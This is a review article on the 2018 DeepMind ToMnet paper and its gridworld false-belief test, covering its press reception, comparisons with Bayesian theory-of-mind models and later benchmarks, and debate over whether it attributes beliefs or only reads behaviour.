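# The reception and critiques of "Machine Theory of Mind" (Rabinowitz et al., 2018)

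## What ToMnet is and what its false-belief test showed

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Neil Rabinowitz, Frank Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain described ToMnet, a neural network that observes simple software agents and predicts what they will do. They released a preprint in February 2018 and published a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In both abstracts, they claim that ToMnet passes a form of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

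Theory of mind is the ability to represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of others and use them to predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). Much of the research since then has focused on false beliefs, because a person's belief about the world makes a difference to the prediction only when it is wrong. If Sally knows where her marble is, a child can predict where she will look just by knowing where the marble is.

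The Sally-Anne test sets up such a case with two dolls. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to her own box while Sally is away. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket. According to Leslie (1994), numerous studies show that children get this right by about age four.

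ToMnet's version of the test takes place in a gridworld. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines a gridworld as a two-dimensional grid of cells on which an agent occupies one cell and moves to adjacent ones. The grids in the ToMnet experiments were 11×11 cells, with randomly placed walls and a few coloured objects. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay where it was. Because the world is so small, the experimenters know exactly what an agent wants and what it has seen.

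### The aim

People know almost nothing about each other's neurons, but they predict each other well by using high-level models of what others want and believe. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a machine that could form such models from behaviour alone. Earlier systems, such as those in the Bayesian theory of mind tradition, began with a hand-built model of the agent as a more or less rational planner. ToMnet has no such model and must learn from scratch how agents behave.

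ToMnet uses meta-learning, which means training on many related cases so that a system learns to adapt quickly to a new one. During training, it receives a small sample of each agent's past behavior and predicts what that agent will do next. For a new agent, it starts with a reasonable expectation of how agents behave and refines it after a few observations. "Machine Theory of Mind" calls the general expectation, stored in the network's weights, a "general theory of mind", and the summary of a single agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". In statistical terms, these are a prior and a posterior.

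The authors also hoped to make AI systems easier for people to understand. They proposed a second system that watches an agent and summarises its behaviour in terms people can understand, rather than redesigning the agent to make its inner workings clear. They wrote that a full machine theory of mind "may well be a grand challenge for AI", and said their contribution was to show that many of the first steps reduce to simple learning problems.

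### How the network works

ToMnet consists of three modules, which Rabinowitz et al. trained together. Its input includes the whole gridworld and every move an agent makes, but not the agent's rewards, identity or field of view (the square area around the agent that it can see).

The character net reads what the agent did in past episodes. An episode is one run through one maze, and its record, written $\tau_{ij}^{(obs)}$ for agent $i$ in episode $j$, lists the state of the grid and the agent's action at every step. A learned network $f_\theta$ turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a summary, and the character net adds these up:

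$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta\left(\tau_{ij}^{(obs)}\right)$$

Because this is a plain sum, the order of the episodes doesn't matter. The sum should capture what stays constant about an agent, such as which object it prefers.

The mental state net reads the current episode $k$ up to the step before the present one, together with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental},i} = g_\phi\left(\left[\tau_{ik}^{(obs)}\right]_{0:t-1},\; e_{\text{char},i}\right)$$

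The mental-state module produces an embedding that can include information about what the agent has come across so far in the current maze. "Mental state" is the designers' name for the module's job. In the main experiments, training never compares this embedding with anything inside the agent and adjusts it only to improve predictions.

The prediction net takes both embeddings and the present state of the grid, $x_t^{(obs)}$, and puts a probability on each of the agent's five possible actions:

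$$\hat{\pi}\left(\,\cdot \mid x_t^{(obs)},\, e_{\text{char}},\, e_{\text{mental}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and $\hat{\pi}$ is ToMnet's estimate of that policy. ToMnet also predicts the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode, and a map of the squares where the agent will spend its time, with later steps counting for less (the successor representation). Training penalises errors in all three outputs equally. For actions the penalty is $-\log \hat{\pi}(a_t)$, which is small when ToMnet gave a high probability to the action $a_t$ that the agent took. Except in the simplest experiment, training ran for two million batches of sixteen examples.

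### From random walkers to trained agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet in stages, leading up to false beliefs. They began with agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, and found that ToMnet's estimates came close to those of optimal Bayesian inference. This did not surprise them, given others' earlier results on neural networks and inference.

The next experiment used agents that could see the whole grid, strongly preferred one of four objects, and planned the best route to it. After observing a single past episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues then imposed a large penalty on every move for a fifth of the agents, which mostly went for the nearest object instead. ToMnet could distinguish the two groups from one past trajectory. The conference version adds a comparison with Bayesian inverse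 reinforcement learning, a method that infers an agent's rewards using a model specified in advance. The two methods performed comparably, but the paper left open whether ToMnet would do as well on harder problems.

The third stage used agents that were themselves neural networks and had learned by trial and error. These agents received the most reward by first reaching a subgoal square and then consuming their preferred object. There were three kinds: blind agents, whose only input was their own last action and reward; sighted agents without memory, which reacted to whatever was in a 5×5 window; and sighted agents with memory. Rabinowitz et al. trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones.

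Those totals come from three kinds of agent, four preferred objects and ten networks per kind. Rabinowitz et al. varied the preferred object by swapping the object channels in an agent's input, instead of training a separate network for each preference. An agent that had learned to seek the blue object, for example, now sought the pink one. The 120 held-out agents therefore come from 30 separately trained networks.

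Rabinowitz et al. also measured what each module contributes on these agents. The table gives ToMnet's prediction error on held-out agents (lower is better). For scale, guessing evenly among five actions would give an error of about 1.61 in the first column.

| Modules feeding the prediction net | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
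| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from knowing the agent's past. The mental state net also helps, most in predicting the agent's next action and very little in predicting which object it will consume.

One result from this stage is directly relevant to the hope of making agents understandable. When Rabinowitz et al. limited the information in the character embedding, it separated the agents by kind and by preferred object. It also split the memoryless agents into two previously unknown groups, one that explored the maze by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

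### The false-belief experiment

To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz et al. added swap events that could give agents such beliefs. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 0.1 probability that the four other objects would instantly change places. An agent with a 5×5 field of view could see this only within two squares of where it stood. If the swap happened entirely out of sight, the agent made the same next move as it would have without the swap, and headed for where its object had been. The agents had encountered swaps in training, so they tended to correct themselves as the episode went on.

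Rabinowitz et al. trained ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 held-out ones. Each set combined ten networks with four preferences. Before each test, ToMnet received four past episodes of the agent being tested.

ToMnet as built has no output for what an agent believes. Rabinowitz et al. therefore examined where it predicted the agent would go, a method borrowed from research on infants and apes, who cannot answer questions about beliefs either. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes a study of this kind in which great apes passed. However, the evidence from looking tests is less reliable than the evidence from the spoken test. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known infant study, which "Machine Theory of Mind" cites, with 160 two-year-olds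 and found no evidence that the children anticipated the agent's action at all. ToMnet's predictions do not have to be inferred from gaze, because it outputs them as probabilities.

The hand-made scenario went as follows. An agent that prefers the blue object sees it, then has to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. There a swap either happens or does not. Without a swap, the best move is to turn back left. By lengthening the path, the authors could put the blue object's old position inside or outside the agent's view at the moment of the swap. They forced the agents along this route and measured how much the swap reduced the probability of the step back, $a_L$:

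$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(a_L \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(a_L \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(a_L \mid \text{no swap})} \times 100\%$$

A value near zero means that the agent carries on as though nothing had happened. For the real agents, the probability of turning back dropped sharply when the swap was within two squares and did not change when it was farther away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern. ToMnet itself saw every swap, just as the child in the Sally-Anne test sees Anne move the marble. It would have failed if it had predicted that agents walk towards wherever their object now is.

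A scenario built by hand might make the network look better than it is, so Rabinowitz et al. also tested swap events in randomly generated mazes. They kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object before reaching the subgoal, and compared what the agent would do next with and without a swap. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. As before, the agents reacted to swaps in view and ignored those out of view, and ToMnet's predictions were much more sensitive to nearby swaps than to distant ones. ToMnet also correctly predicted that agents would adjust later to swaps they had missed.

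ToMnet's predictions did not match the agents' behavior exactly. The agents' sight has a sharp limit, but ToMnet predicted that events beyond it would still have some influence on them. A child passes the Sally-Anne test by answering "the basket", whereas ToMnet's result is a similarity in shape between two curves. Because no fixed pass mark exists for that similarity, "passes" has a looser meaning when applied to ToMnet.

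Rabinowitz et al. then trained ToMnet on a population of agents with different fields of view, including 3×3 and 9×9. The input did not specify how far each agent could see, so ToMnet had to infer this from past behaviour. The patterns were clearer than before, and ToMnet's predictions differed between short-sighted and long-sighted agents in roughly the same way as the agents themselves did.

In the experiment's most important control, Rabinowitz et al. trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where swaps never happened, then tested it on swaps. Its curves were qualitatively identical to those of the ToMnet trained with swaps, which they called the "most surprising" of their findings. Without swaps, an object always stays where an agent last saw it, so the training data contain no example of an agent acting on an outdated location. The data do contain many agents that ignore objects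 they have not yet seen, and ToMnet may have learned the limits of their sight from that. Rabinowitz et al. did not establish how it made its predictions. Critics later asked whether ToMnet does more than behaviour reading, which is predicting others from observable cues without representing their mental states.

The control also bears on a more recent explanation of ToMnet's success. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin built their own version, ToMnet-N, and described it in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). ToMnet-N predicted trajectories accurately in a Sally-Anne style test. They attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, helped by training data of which about 10% covered false-belief scenarios. That may be right about ToMnet-N, which leaves out the module for past trajectories and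 predicts one action at a time. But they describe no run without the false-belief data, and when Rabinowitz et al. removed such data, their result held.

### Asking for the belief itself

Predicted movements reveal a belief only if the agent acts on it, so Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to study beliefs directly in a separate experiment. They gave each agent an extra output that reported, at every step, where it believed the four objects and the subgoal were. For each of these five items, the output assigned probabilities to the 121 squares of the grid and to the possibility that the item was gone. ToMnet received a matching output and learned to predict these reports. Its input was still only the agent's visible behaviour, but the agents' reports served as the correct answers in training.

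ToMnet learned to predict the agents' reported beliefs fairly well. Its predictions changed after a swap in the agent's view but not after a swap out of view. They also reflected the longer range over which 9×9 agents update their beliefs, though with the same blurred edge. The reports are read out from the memory that also drives the agent's policy, but they don't cause its actions. ToMnet was therefore predicting what an agent would report, which may differ from what drives its behavior.

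The authors doubted that this method would scale, for two reasons. First, it needs other agents' beliefs as training labels, and outside a simulation nobody has a complete, step-by-step record of what others believe. People do have some access to their own mental states, and the authors thought this might be a rich enough substitute, but they left the question open. Second, predicting what someone believes about every aspect of the world is intractable. People seem to work out others' beliefs as needed.

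### The limits the authors set

Rabinowitz and colleagues described their experiments, all set in gridworlds, as simple illustrations of an idea, and named 3D visual environments as a next step. The observer in these experiments saw everything. In ordinary social life the observer's view is partial too, and people often have to work out what someone else knows that they don't. The conference version also lists better data efficiency in training as future work.

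Each maze also held only one agent, which ToMnet observed without acting or having any stake in the outcome. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises the 2018 work for modelling beliefs in a single-agent setting and never feeding changes in belief into planning among several agents. Later work has moved toward multi-agent settings with Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style network to predict a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, though the labels for those intentions still come from the simulation. *ToM2Vec* (2026) sets the Sally-Anne test in an Overcooked kitchen with eight cupboards.

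Rabinowitz et al. gave ToMnet's design little credit for how well it did on false beliefs. They called the architecture "very straightforward" and wrote in the preprint that the ability should not be attributed to any special feature of it. In the conference version, they said only that such an explanation was unlikely. They thought a theory of mind that includes false beliefs "can arise simply by observing competent agents" that act on a partial view of the world.

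## The 2018 reception and the objection that the setting was too narrow

Rabinowitz and colleagues posted their preprint on 21 February 2018. A week later, *New Scientist* covered their model, ToMnet, in *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others* (Revell, 2018). The article ran under the claim that DeepMind's AI "has developed a theory of mind" and had passed a psychological test that most children cannot pass until around age four.

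Revell is more careful in the article itself. He credits ToMnet with "some basic theory of mind" and mentions a debate about whether it truly has one. But he also writes that ToMnet can "understand" that agents may hold false beliefs, and a box on animal minds lists ToMnet beside the apes and birds that may share this ability. Rabinowitz encouraged the stronger reading, telling Revell that the network could "figure out when agents will have false beliefs about the world".

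The comparison with four-year-olds is the weakest part of Revell's story, because ToMnet and children were never given the same test. Revell blurs the difference further by having Anne answer the question about where Sally will look, so that ToMnet "plays the role of Anne". In the usual version, Anne is one of the dolls and the watching child answers the question, so ToMnet's role corresponds to the child's.

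Revell also asked outside scientists for comment. Christopher Lucas of the University of Edinburgh thought programs that mimic such abilities could teach researchers more about humans and animals. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, expected that such work could make chatbots "seem a lot like humans". Both comments are favorable, but neither endorses the headline, because Lucas was talking about mimicry and Bryson about how a chatbot would seem. Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute disagreed with the claim outright, arguing that an 11-by-11 grid is too simplistic a setting for anyone to say they have captured the idea of theory of mind.

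Machine-learning researchers took the work seriously from the start. Rabinowitz presented it to a Stanford course in April, with the preprint as the main reading, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the shorter version for July. They evidently found the method interesting, but we can't infer from this that they accepted the psychology.

Revell reports Wagner's objection in one sentence, without an argument. It could mean that a grid with four coloured objects leaves out most of what people use theory of mind for, such as understanding lies, embarrassment and conversation. Nobody disputes that, and Rabinowitz and colleagues had called their experiments simple illustrations. It could also mean that success in such a small world may not carry over to any other, which is a more interesting complaint. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, made a similar point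 that July in Matthew Hutson's article on ToMnet for *Science*. He thought ToMnet inferred beliefs more efficiently than his own group's model but was more tied to the setting it was trained in. In the same article, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik said that the network still did not match children, who would probably pass such a test the first time they met it.

### The rival approach

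The model Tenenbaum had in mind belongs to Bayesian theory of mind, which he developed with Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and others. It starts from an assumption that ToMnet does without: agents plan. The modeller writes down how an agent with given beliefs and desires would act if it chose sensible means to its ends, with some allowance for error. The model then runs this description backwards. It watches what an agent does and asks which beliefs and desires would have made those actions likely. By Bayes' rule,

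$$P(\text{beliefs, desires} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{beliefs, desires}) \times P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

Suppose an agent walks past a pink object to reach a blue one further on. A reasonable planner would take that path perhaps one time in twenty if it preferred pink, and perhaps sixteen times in twenty if it preferred blue. An observer who initially thought both preferences equally likely should then be about 94% sure that the agent prefers blue.

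The Bayesian models can naturally represent false beliefs. As Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) explain in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, these models treat the gridworld as a problem in which the agent may see only part of the true state. The imagined agent therefore plans from what it believes. If it last saw the blue object on the left, and the object has since moved unseen, the agent still plans to go left.

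Jara-Ettinger, who made the case for this approach again in 2019, and others think the built-in assumption that agents take sensible routes to their goals has two advantages. A planner can work out a route through an unfamiliar maze, so an added wall changes the prediction without retraining. The model also has little left to learn about each agent, roughly what it wants and how strongly it avoids effort. ToMnet has to learn all of this from examples, 32 million of them in most of the 2018 experiments.

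However, the assumption may be false. Nguyen and Gonzalez object that people often do not maximise utility, and that their decisions are limited by what they can store and recall. ToMnet's results include a small example of this problem in the memoryless agents that explored by always following the wall on one side. A model that considers only goals and the effort of travel cannot represent this habit unless someone adds it.

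### ToMnet's successor against a planner

Tenenbaum's 2018 judgement implies that the planner should hold up better than the network if the setting changes. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, tested this prediction in *AGENT* (2021).

AGENT is a set of 8,400 short 3D animations modelled on experiments with infants. A simple shape, such as a cone, moves around walls, ramps and gaps to reach objects. In each trial, a model first watches one or more videos of a particular agent, then a test video in which that agent behaves either as expected or surprisingly. For example, an agent that has always gone to one object now goes to the other, or an agent jumps even though the obstacle is gone. The animations cover four scenarios: preferences between goals, efficient movement, hidden obstacles, and trade-offs between the value of an object and the effort of reaching it. The score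 is the share of pairs of test videos in which the model rates the surprising video as more surprising than the expected one, so guessing would give 50%. Individual human observers scored 91%.

The first model tested was ToMnet-G, which keeps ToMnet's basic design. It condenses the earlier videos into a character embedding, combines this with the opening state of the test scene, and predicts the agent's path. Shu and colleagues added a graph neural network that represents the agent, each object, and each obstacle as separate nodes. The surprise score rises as the agent moves further from the predicted path.

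The second, BIPaCK, is a Bayesian planner with a physics simulator inside. It rebuilds the scene in rough form and computes the path $\hat{\Gamma}$ that a sensible agent would take:

$$\hat{\Gamma} = \underset{\Gamma}{\arg\max}\,\Big[\, R(\Gamma) - \sum_{t} c_t(\Gamma) \,\Big]$$

Here $R(\Gamma)$ is the agent's reward for the object at which the path $\Gamma$ ends, or 0 if it doesn't end at an object. The cost $c_t(\Gamma)$ of step $t$ depends on the force needed to make it. BIPaCK infers the rewards and costs by trying many values and giving more weight to those whose planned path is close to the observed one. The likelihood is $e^{-\beta \mathcal{D}(\Gamma, \hat{\Gamma})}$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the two paths and $\beta$ is set to 0.2. BIPaCK first does this with the training videos, and then adjusts the weights to the individual agent.

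Shu and colleagues trained both models on everything, and then again with parts of the material held back for the test.

| Held back from training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial within a scenario | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario | 71% | 94% |

When nothing is held out of training, ToMnet-G does about as well as a person. On unfamiliar material it loses most of its advantage over chance, while BIPaCK's performance hardly changes. ToMnet-G does better when a whole scenario is held out than when one type of trial is, probably because each network trained on three scenarios in the third row and only one in the second.

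The scores on individual trial types are more informative than the averages. In one type, the surprising agent passes straight through a wall. After training on the other trials about efficient movement, ToMnet-G ranked these pairs correctly only 5% of the time, nearly always giving the higher surprise score to the agent that did not pass through the wall. It had apparently learned that agents take direct routes but not that walls are solid. On trials about trade-offs between value and effort, with one type held out of training, it scored 48%, no better than guessing.

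Even the 90% partly overstates ToMnet-G's ability. In two types of preference trial, the agent always moves away from whichever object has the harder obstacle in front of it, and ToMnet-G scored 100% on both. In the two types where this cue doesn't help, it scored 57% and 67%. Shu and colleagues conclude that it was using the cue as a shortcut rather than reasoning about costs and preferences. Researchers who study infants design control trials to detect such shortcuts.

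But BIPaCK had advantages. It came with a planner, a physics engine and the assumption that agents pursue objects, and working these out is the hard part of the benchmark. The scores above also rest on exact information about where everything in the scene is, which a camera in a real room would not supply. ToMnet-G had only 1,920 training trials, compared with 32 million examples in 2018. Shu and colleagues write that training from scratch on their data alone will not work, and suggest that training on a wider range of physical scenes might help the network. So the result supports Tenenbaum on how the two approaches generalise from little data, but it does not show how far a network of this kind could get with much more.

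AGENT also doesn't test the well-known claim that ToMnet can recognise false beliefs. It contains no false-belief trials because Shu and colleagues wanted to test what children grasp before they can pass such tasks.

### The same weakness inside a gridworld

If ToMnet's only problem were that its environment was too simple, models based on it should do well in another simple environment. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic et al., also 2021) provides one, a flat grid seen from above in which simple shapes represent agents and objects. The benchmark follows the same pattern as AGENT, with eight introductory trials followed by an expected or an unexpected outcome.

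BIB differs in how it separates practice from test. Gandhi and colleagues supply 28,000 practice episodes, each of which teaches one part of what the test requires. In some, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In others, an agent repeatedly picks one of two objects right beside it. The test combines these parts by showing an agent that consistently goes to one of two objects, both some distance away, and then swapping the objects' positions. A model that has understood the agent should expect it to go to the same object in its new location. Infants of five and nine months seem to expect something similar. In a study by Amanda Woodward, they looked longer when a hand that had always reached for one toy reached for the other.

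Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks that borrow ToMnet's idea of condensing an agent's past into an embedding. Two predict the agent's actions and one predicts the next frame of the video. On the preference test they scored 26%, 48% and 48%, where guessing gives 50%. The two that scored 48% mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had done before. The network that scored 26% did worse than guessing because it had learned that the agent preferred a place, when the agent preferred an object.

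All three models scored 93% or more at predicting that an agent would take a short route once an obstacle was gone. But two of them predicted the same efficiency for agents that had wandered about pointlessly in the introductory trials, so they modeled agents in general well but failed to account for how a particular agent had behaved.

This is a reversal, because telling agents apart by their preferences was one of the things the 2018 network did best. Differences in training probably explain it. ToMnet's training agents walked across mazes to their preferred objects, just as its test agents did, whereas no training episode in BIB shows an agent both choosing between objects and travelling a distance to reach one. Gandhi and colleagues criticize the 2018 work for drawing its training and test episodes from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract or flexible the network's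 performance was.

The criticism is right about most of the 2018 experiments. New agents and new mazes are a real test, but they were drawn from the same distribution as the ones used in training. The criticism doesn't account for the control experiment in which ToMnet handled swap events although its training had contained none. That result is some evidence against Tenenbaum's view, and it concerns false beliefs, which neither benchmark covers. It is still only a modest step beyond the training data, since the grid, the objects and the agents stayed the same.

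BIB shifts Wagner's objection, because the size of the grid matters less than how far the situations a network must predict differ from those it trained on. A gridworld is rich enough to expose this problem, and a richer setting does not remove it. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* describes a robot that learned to predict another robot's behaviour by sight. Using physical robots addresses the complaint about toy worlds, but it leaves open whether such an observer could predict a partner with different habits in a different room.

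None of these studies tested the 2018 network itself. ToMnet-G represents scenes differently and predicts whole paths instead of single steps, and the BIB networks share little with ToMnet beyond the embedding of an agent's past. Their failures make it likely that the original would also have done poorly in situations very different from its training, because it learns in the same way and has no more built-in knowledge. But they are not evidence against its results in the mazes it was trained for.

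### How people do in the same grid

Revell's comparison with children raises the question of how well people predict these agents, which can be answered within the gridworld. Nguyen and Gonzalez point out that Rabinowitz and colleagues never compared ToMnet's results with those of human observers, and they ran such a comparison for their own model, also on an 11×11 grid with four coloured objects.

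Their observer is neither a neural network nor a Bayesian planner. It is a model of human memory. It stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome, and recalls recent and frequent experiences more readily. To judge an action $k$ in a given square, it averages the outcomes $x_i$ it has stored for that choice, weighting each by the probability $p_i$ of recalling it:

$$V_k = \sum_i p_i\, x_i$$

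Nguyen and Gonzalez used settings for forgetting and noise that were common in earlier research instead of fitting them to the task. The observer watched agents that had learned by trial and error to seek one of the four objects, then predicted which object each would take in a new grid. It was right 60% of the time when the preferred object was closer than the nearest alternative or about as close, and 35% of the time when it was at least four steps farther away, compared with 25% for guessing. The agents also did worse in those grids, often taking a nearer object instead.

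The 198 people who took the same test also found the harder grids more difficult, and Nguyen and Gonzalez found no statistically significant difference between their accuracy and the model's. This is weaker evidence than a demonstrated match, particularly because each person saw only six test grids. The people also had less practice, watching 20 episodes compared with the model's 500.

Each participant also answered questions on three theory of mind skills: judging false beliefs, following chains such as "X believes that Y thinks", and taking another person's point of view. Nguyen and Gonzalez found no significant correlation between success in the gridworld and any of the three. With four questions per skill and six grids, the measures are coarse and could easily have missed a weak link. But if there is no link, people can predict gridworld agents well without being especially good at theory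 of mind, which would support Wagner's complaint more strongly than the size of the grid does.

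## Does ToMnet attribute beliefs or only read behaviour?

If people can predict gridworld agents without being especially good at theory of mind, a network may be able to predict them without any theory of mind. Psychologists have argued over a similar possibility in animals since Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. An animal could pass a false-belief test just by following a rule about behaviour. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, give the example of expecting an agent to choose the container where the reward was put while that agent was present. A child who used this rule would correctly predict that Sally will look in her basket, and so pass the Sally-Anne test, without knowing that Sally has beliefs.

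Psychologists call this behaviour reading. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the difference as two chains of inference. If $s$ is a situation anyone can observe, $c$ is the other individual's mental state and $b$ is what that individual does next, then

$$\text{mind reading: } s \to c \to b \qquad\qquad \text{behaviour reading: } s \to b$$

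A mind reader that infers a mental state from what it observes, and then predicts behaviour from that state, also knows which observations predict which behaviour. A behaviour reader with the right rule would therefore pass any test that a mind reader would pass. Sceptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli conclude that the usual experiments cannot provide evidence of mind reading in animals, even in principle.

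### A rule for the gridworld

The same substitution works for ToMnet. An agent with a 5×5 field of view sees two squares in each direction. Suppose it prefers the blue object, sees it in column 2, and walks along the row to a subgoal in column 7. A swap then puts the pink object in column 2 and the blue one in a far corner. An observer who attributes beliefs reasons that the agent could not see the swap, still thinks the blue object is in column 2, and will turn back left. An observer who follows the rule "ignore changes more than two squares from the agent" also predicts a left turn, because that is what the agent would do if there had been no swap. If the subgoal is in column 4, the change happens two squares away, and both observers expect the agent to react.

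Either observer would therefore produce the main result of the false-belief experiment, a strong reaction to swaps within two squares and none beyond. But the rule must also cover the agents' later behaviour, because they correct themselves when they come across the change. It becomes something like "expect the agent to treat each square as it was when last within two squares of the agent". To apply this rule, an observer needs a second map of the grid that records what the agent last saw instead of what is there now. Such a map looks a lot like a representation of the agent's beliefs. ToMnet could store one, since its mental-state embedding is an 11×11 grid with 32 numbers for each square, but Rabinowitz and colleagues did not establish what the embedding stores.

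A much simpler observer could also produce part of the result. The tests measured how much a swap changed ToMnet's predictions, and a network that ignored distant objects when predicting the next step would show no change after a distant swap, whatever the agent had seen. One check would be to compare agents that had seen the blue object with agents at the same distance that had not, because only agents that had seen it have a reason to turn back. In their test on random mazes, Rabinowitz and colleagues kept only the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object, so their results do not include this comparison.

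Their two controls do exclude some simple rules. The network trained without swaps had never encountered a distant change, so it cannot have learned from examples to ignore one. In training, it could also have predicted the agent's path by checking whether the agent had seen the blue object and then using that object's current position. This strategy always works when objects stay put, but after an unseen swap it would predict that the agent heads for the object's new position, which is the mistake young children make about Sally. ToMnet avoided this mistake, perhaps because its training showed many agents ignoring objects they had not yet seen.

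The mixed fields of view are harder for a behaviour reader to handle because no single cut-off distance works for every agent. A swap three squares away is invisible to a 5×5 agent but visible to a 9×9 agent, which sees four squares in each direction. ToMnet had to estimate each agent's range from its past behaviour. It easily told blind and 3×3 agents apart from the others but barely distinguished 7×7 from 9×9 agents. Because the range is hidden, this result is the best evidence that ToMnet does more than respond to surface cues. Still, a behaviour reader could store the same property as "this agent reacts to things up to four squares away", without any notion of seeing or believing.

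### Praise for a behaviour reader

Shevlin and Halina, who work on the philosophy of mind and cognition at Cambridge, write that psychologists would classify ToMnet as a behaviour reader. They call it an "excellent example" of how well a machine can learn to predict social behaviour, and think the classification makes the study more interesting. Psychologists had long suspected that behaviour reading is enough to pass the traditional tests of theory of mind, but could not demonstrate it in animals, whose full learning history they never know. Shevlin and Halina also call the study a "success story" for the use of psychological terms in AI, because ToMnet's designers took their tests and standards from cognitive science.

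Their warning is for the rest of the field. They have no quarrel with words such as "memory" and "learning", which are either broad or have a separate technical meaning in computing. They worry about terms with a long and disputed history in psychology, such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind", and they give three reasons for care:

- Psychologists still dispute whether many of these terms apply to animals, and have developed standards of evidence for using them. If AI researchers use the words without the standards, the two fields will misunderstand each other.
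- The terms carry moral and legal weight. A reader may think that an "intrinsically motivated" agent has desires, or even responsibilities. Policymakers and journalists often can't tell when a word has only a technical meaning, and the confusion can lead to panic, bad laws and, when the technology disappoints, funding cuts.
- Familiar words may hide what is new about machines. Doctored images fool machine vision in ways that rarely fool people, yet it outperforms people on some medical scans. A new term might describe it better than "perception" does. Shevlin and Halina call this their most speculative reason.

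The second reason fits the *New Scientist* headline about ToMnet, although Shevlin and Halina do not hold researchers responsible for sensational reporting.

However, they classify ToMnet hastily. They don't discuss the control without swaps or the mixed fields of view, and they give no direct evidence that the network lacks a representation of beliefs. Their most striking conclusion depends on that lack, because if ToMnet did learn to track what agents believe, it would not show that behaviour reading is enough. Someone can know everything a network was trained on without knowing what it learned, and they warn elsewhere in the article that neural networks can be opaque even to their makers.

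Halina's earlier article offers a better argument for their view, although its purpose was to defend research on chimpanzees. She argues that the sceptics' problem affects every theory about things nobody can observe, because one can always replace the unobserved thing with a rule connecting the observations. No single experiment can rule out behaviour reading, but a varied set of experiments can provide evidence against it. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see food when the rival faces away, when its eyes are closed and when an opaque barrier is in the way. These situations look different, but in all of them the rival can't see the food.

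ToMnet's experiments have no such variety. Apart from the blind agents, an agent in the 2018 mazes misses a swap only because it is too far away. Distance is therefore an observable cue common to the false-belief tests, and Halina accepts that such a cue would undermine a claim of mind reading. By her standard, the experiments do not show that ToMnet attributes beliefs. She and Shevlin drew a stronger conclusion in 2019, that ToMnet does not attribute them.

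### Possible shortcuts

*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash et al., 2022) raises a similar doubt about deep learning research on theory of mind in general. Training optimises a network only for its score, so the network can learn a shortcut that scores well, even on a task that researchers chose because people need theory of mind for it.

Their main example comes from an earlier experiment in which some of the same researchers trained a subordinate agent to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it, as chimpanzees do. The subordinate seemed to take the dominant agent's perspective, but it could have succeeded by combining the positions of the two agents and the food with the direction the dominant agent was facing.

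Aru and colleagues list other tasks with possible shortcuts, including simulated false-belief tests, which they think a network could solve from "positions and distances between elements". Their reference list shows that the two systems they have in mind here are ToMnet and an earlier version of Nguyen and Gonzalez's memory model. They add that they are not claiming the systems they list actually used these shortcuts. Later they are less careful and refer to "the fact that" deep learning agents use shortcuts in such tasks. Only the cautious claim has support for ToMnet. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G used a shortcut, but Aru and colleagues report no such test of the original.

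The proposed shortcut is also hard to distinguish from belief attribution, because positions and distances in the gridworld determine what an agent can see. An observer who attributes beliefs has to use them too, just as a child has to notice that Sally has left the room. Showing that ToMnet relies on distance would settle the question only if it still relied on distance when an object's distance no longer indicated whether the agent could see it.

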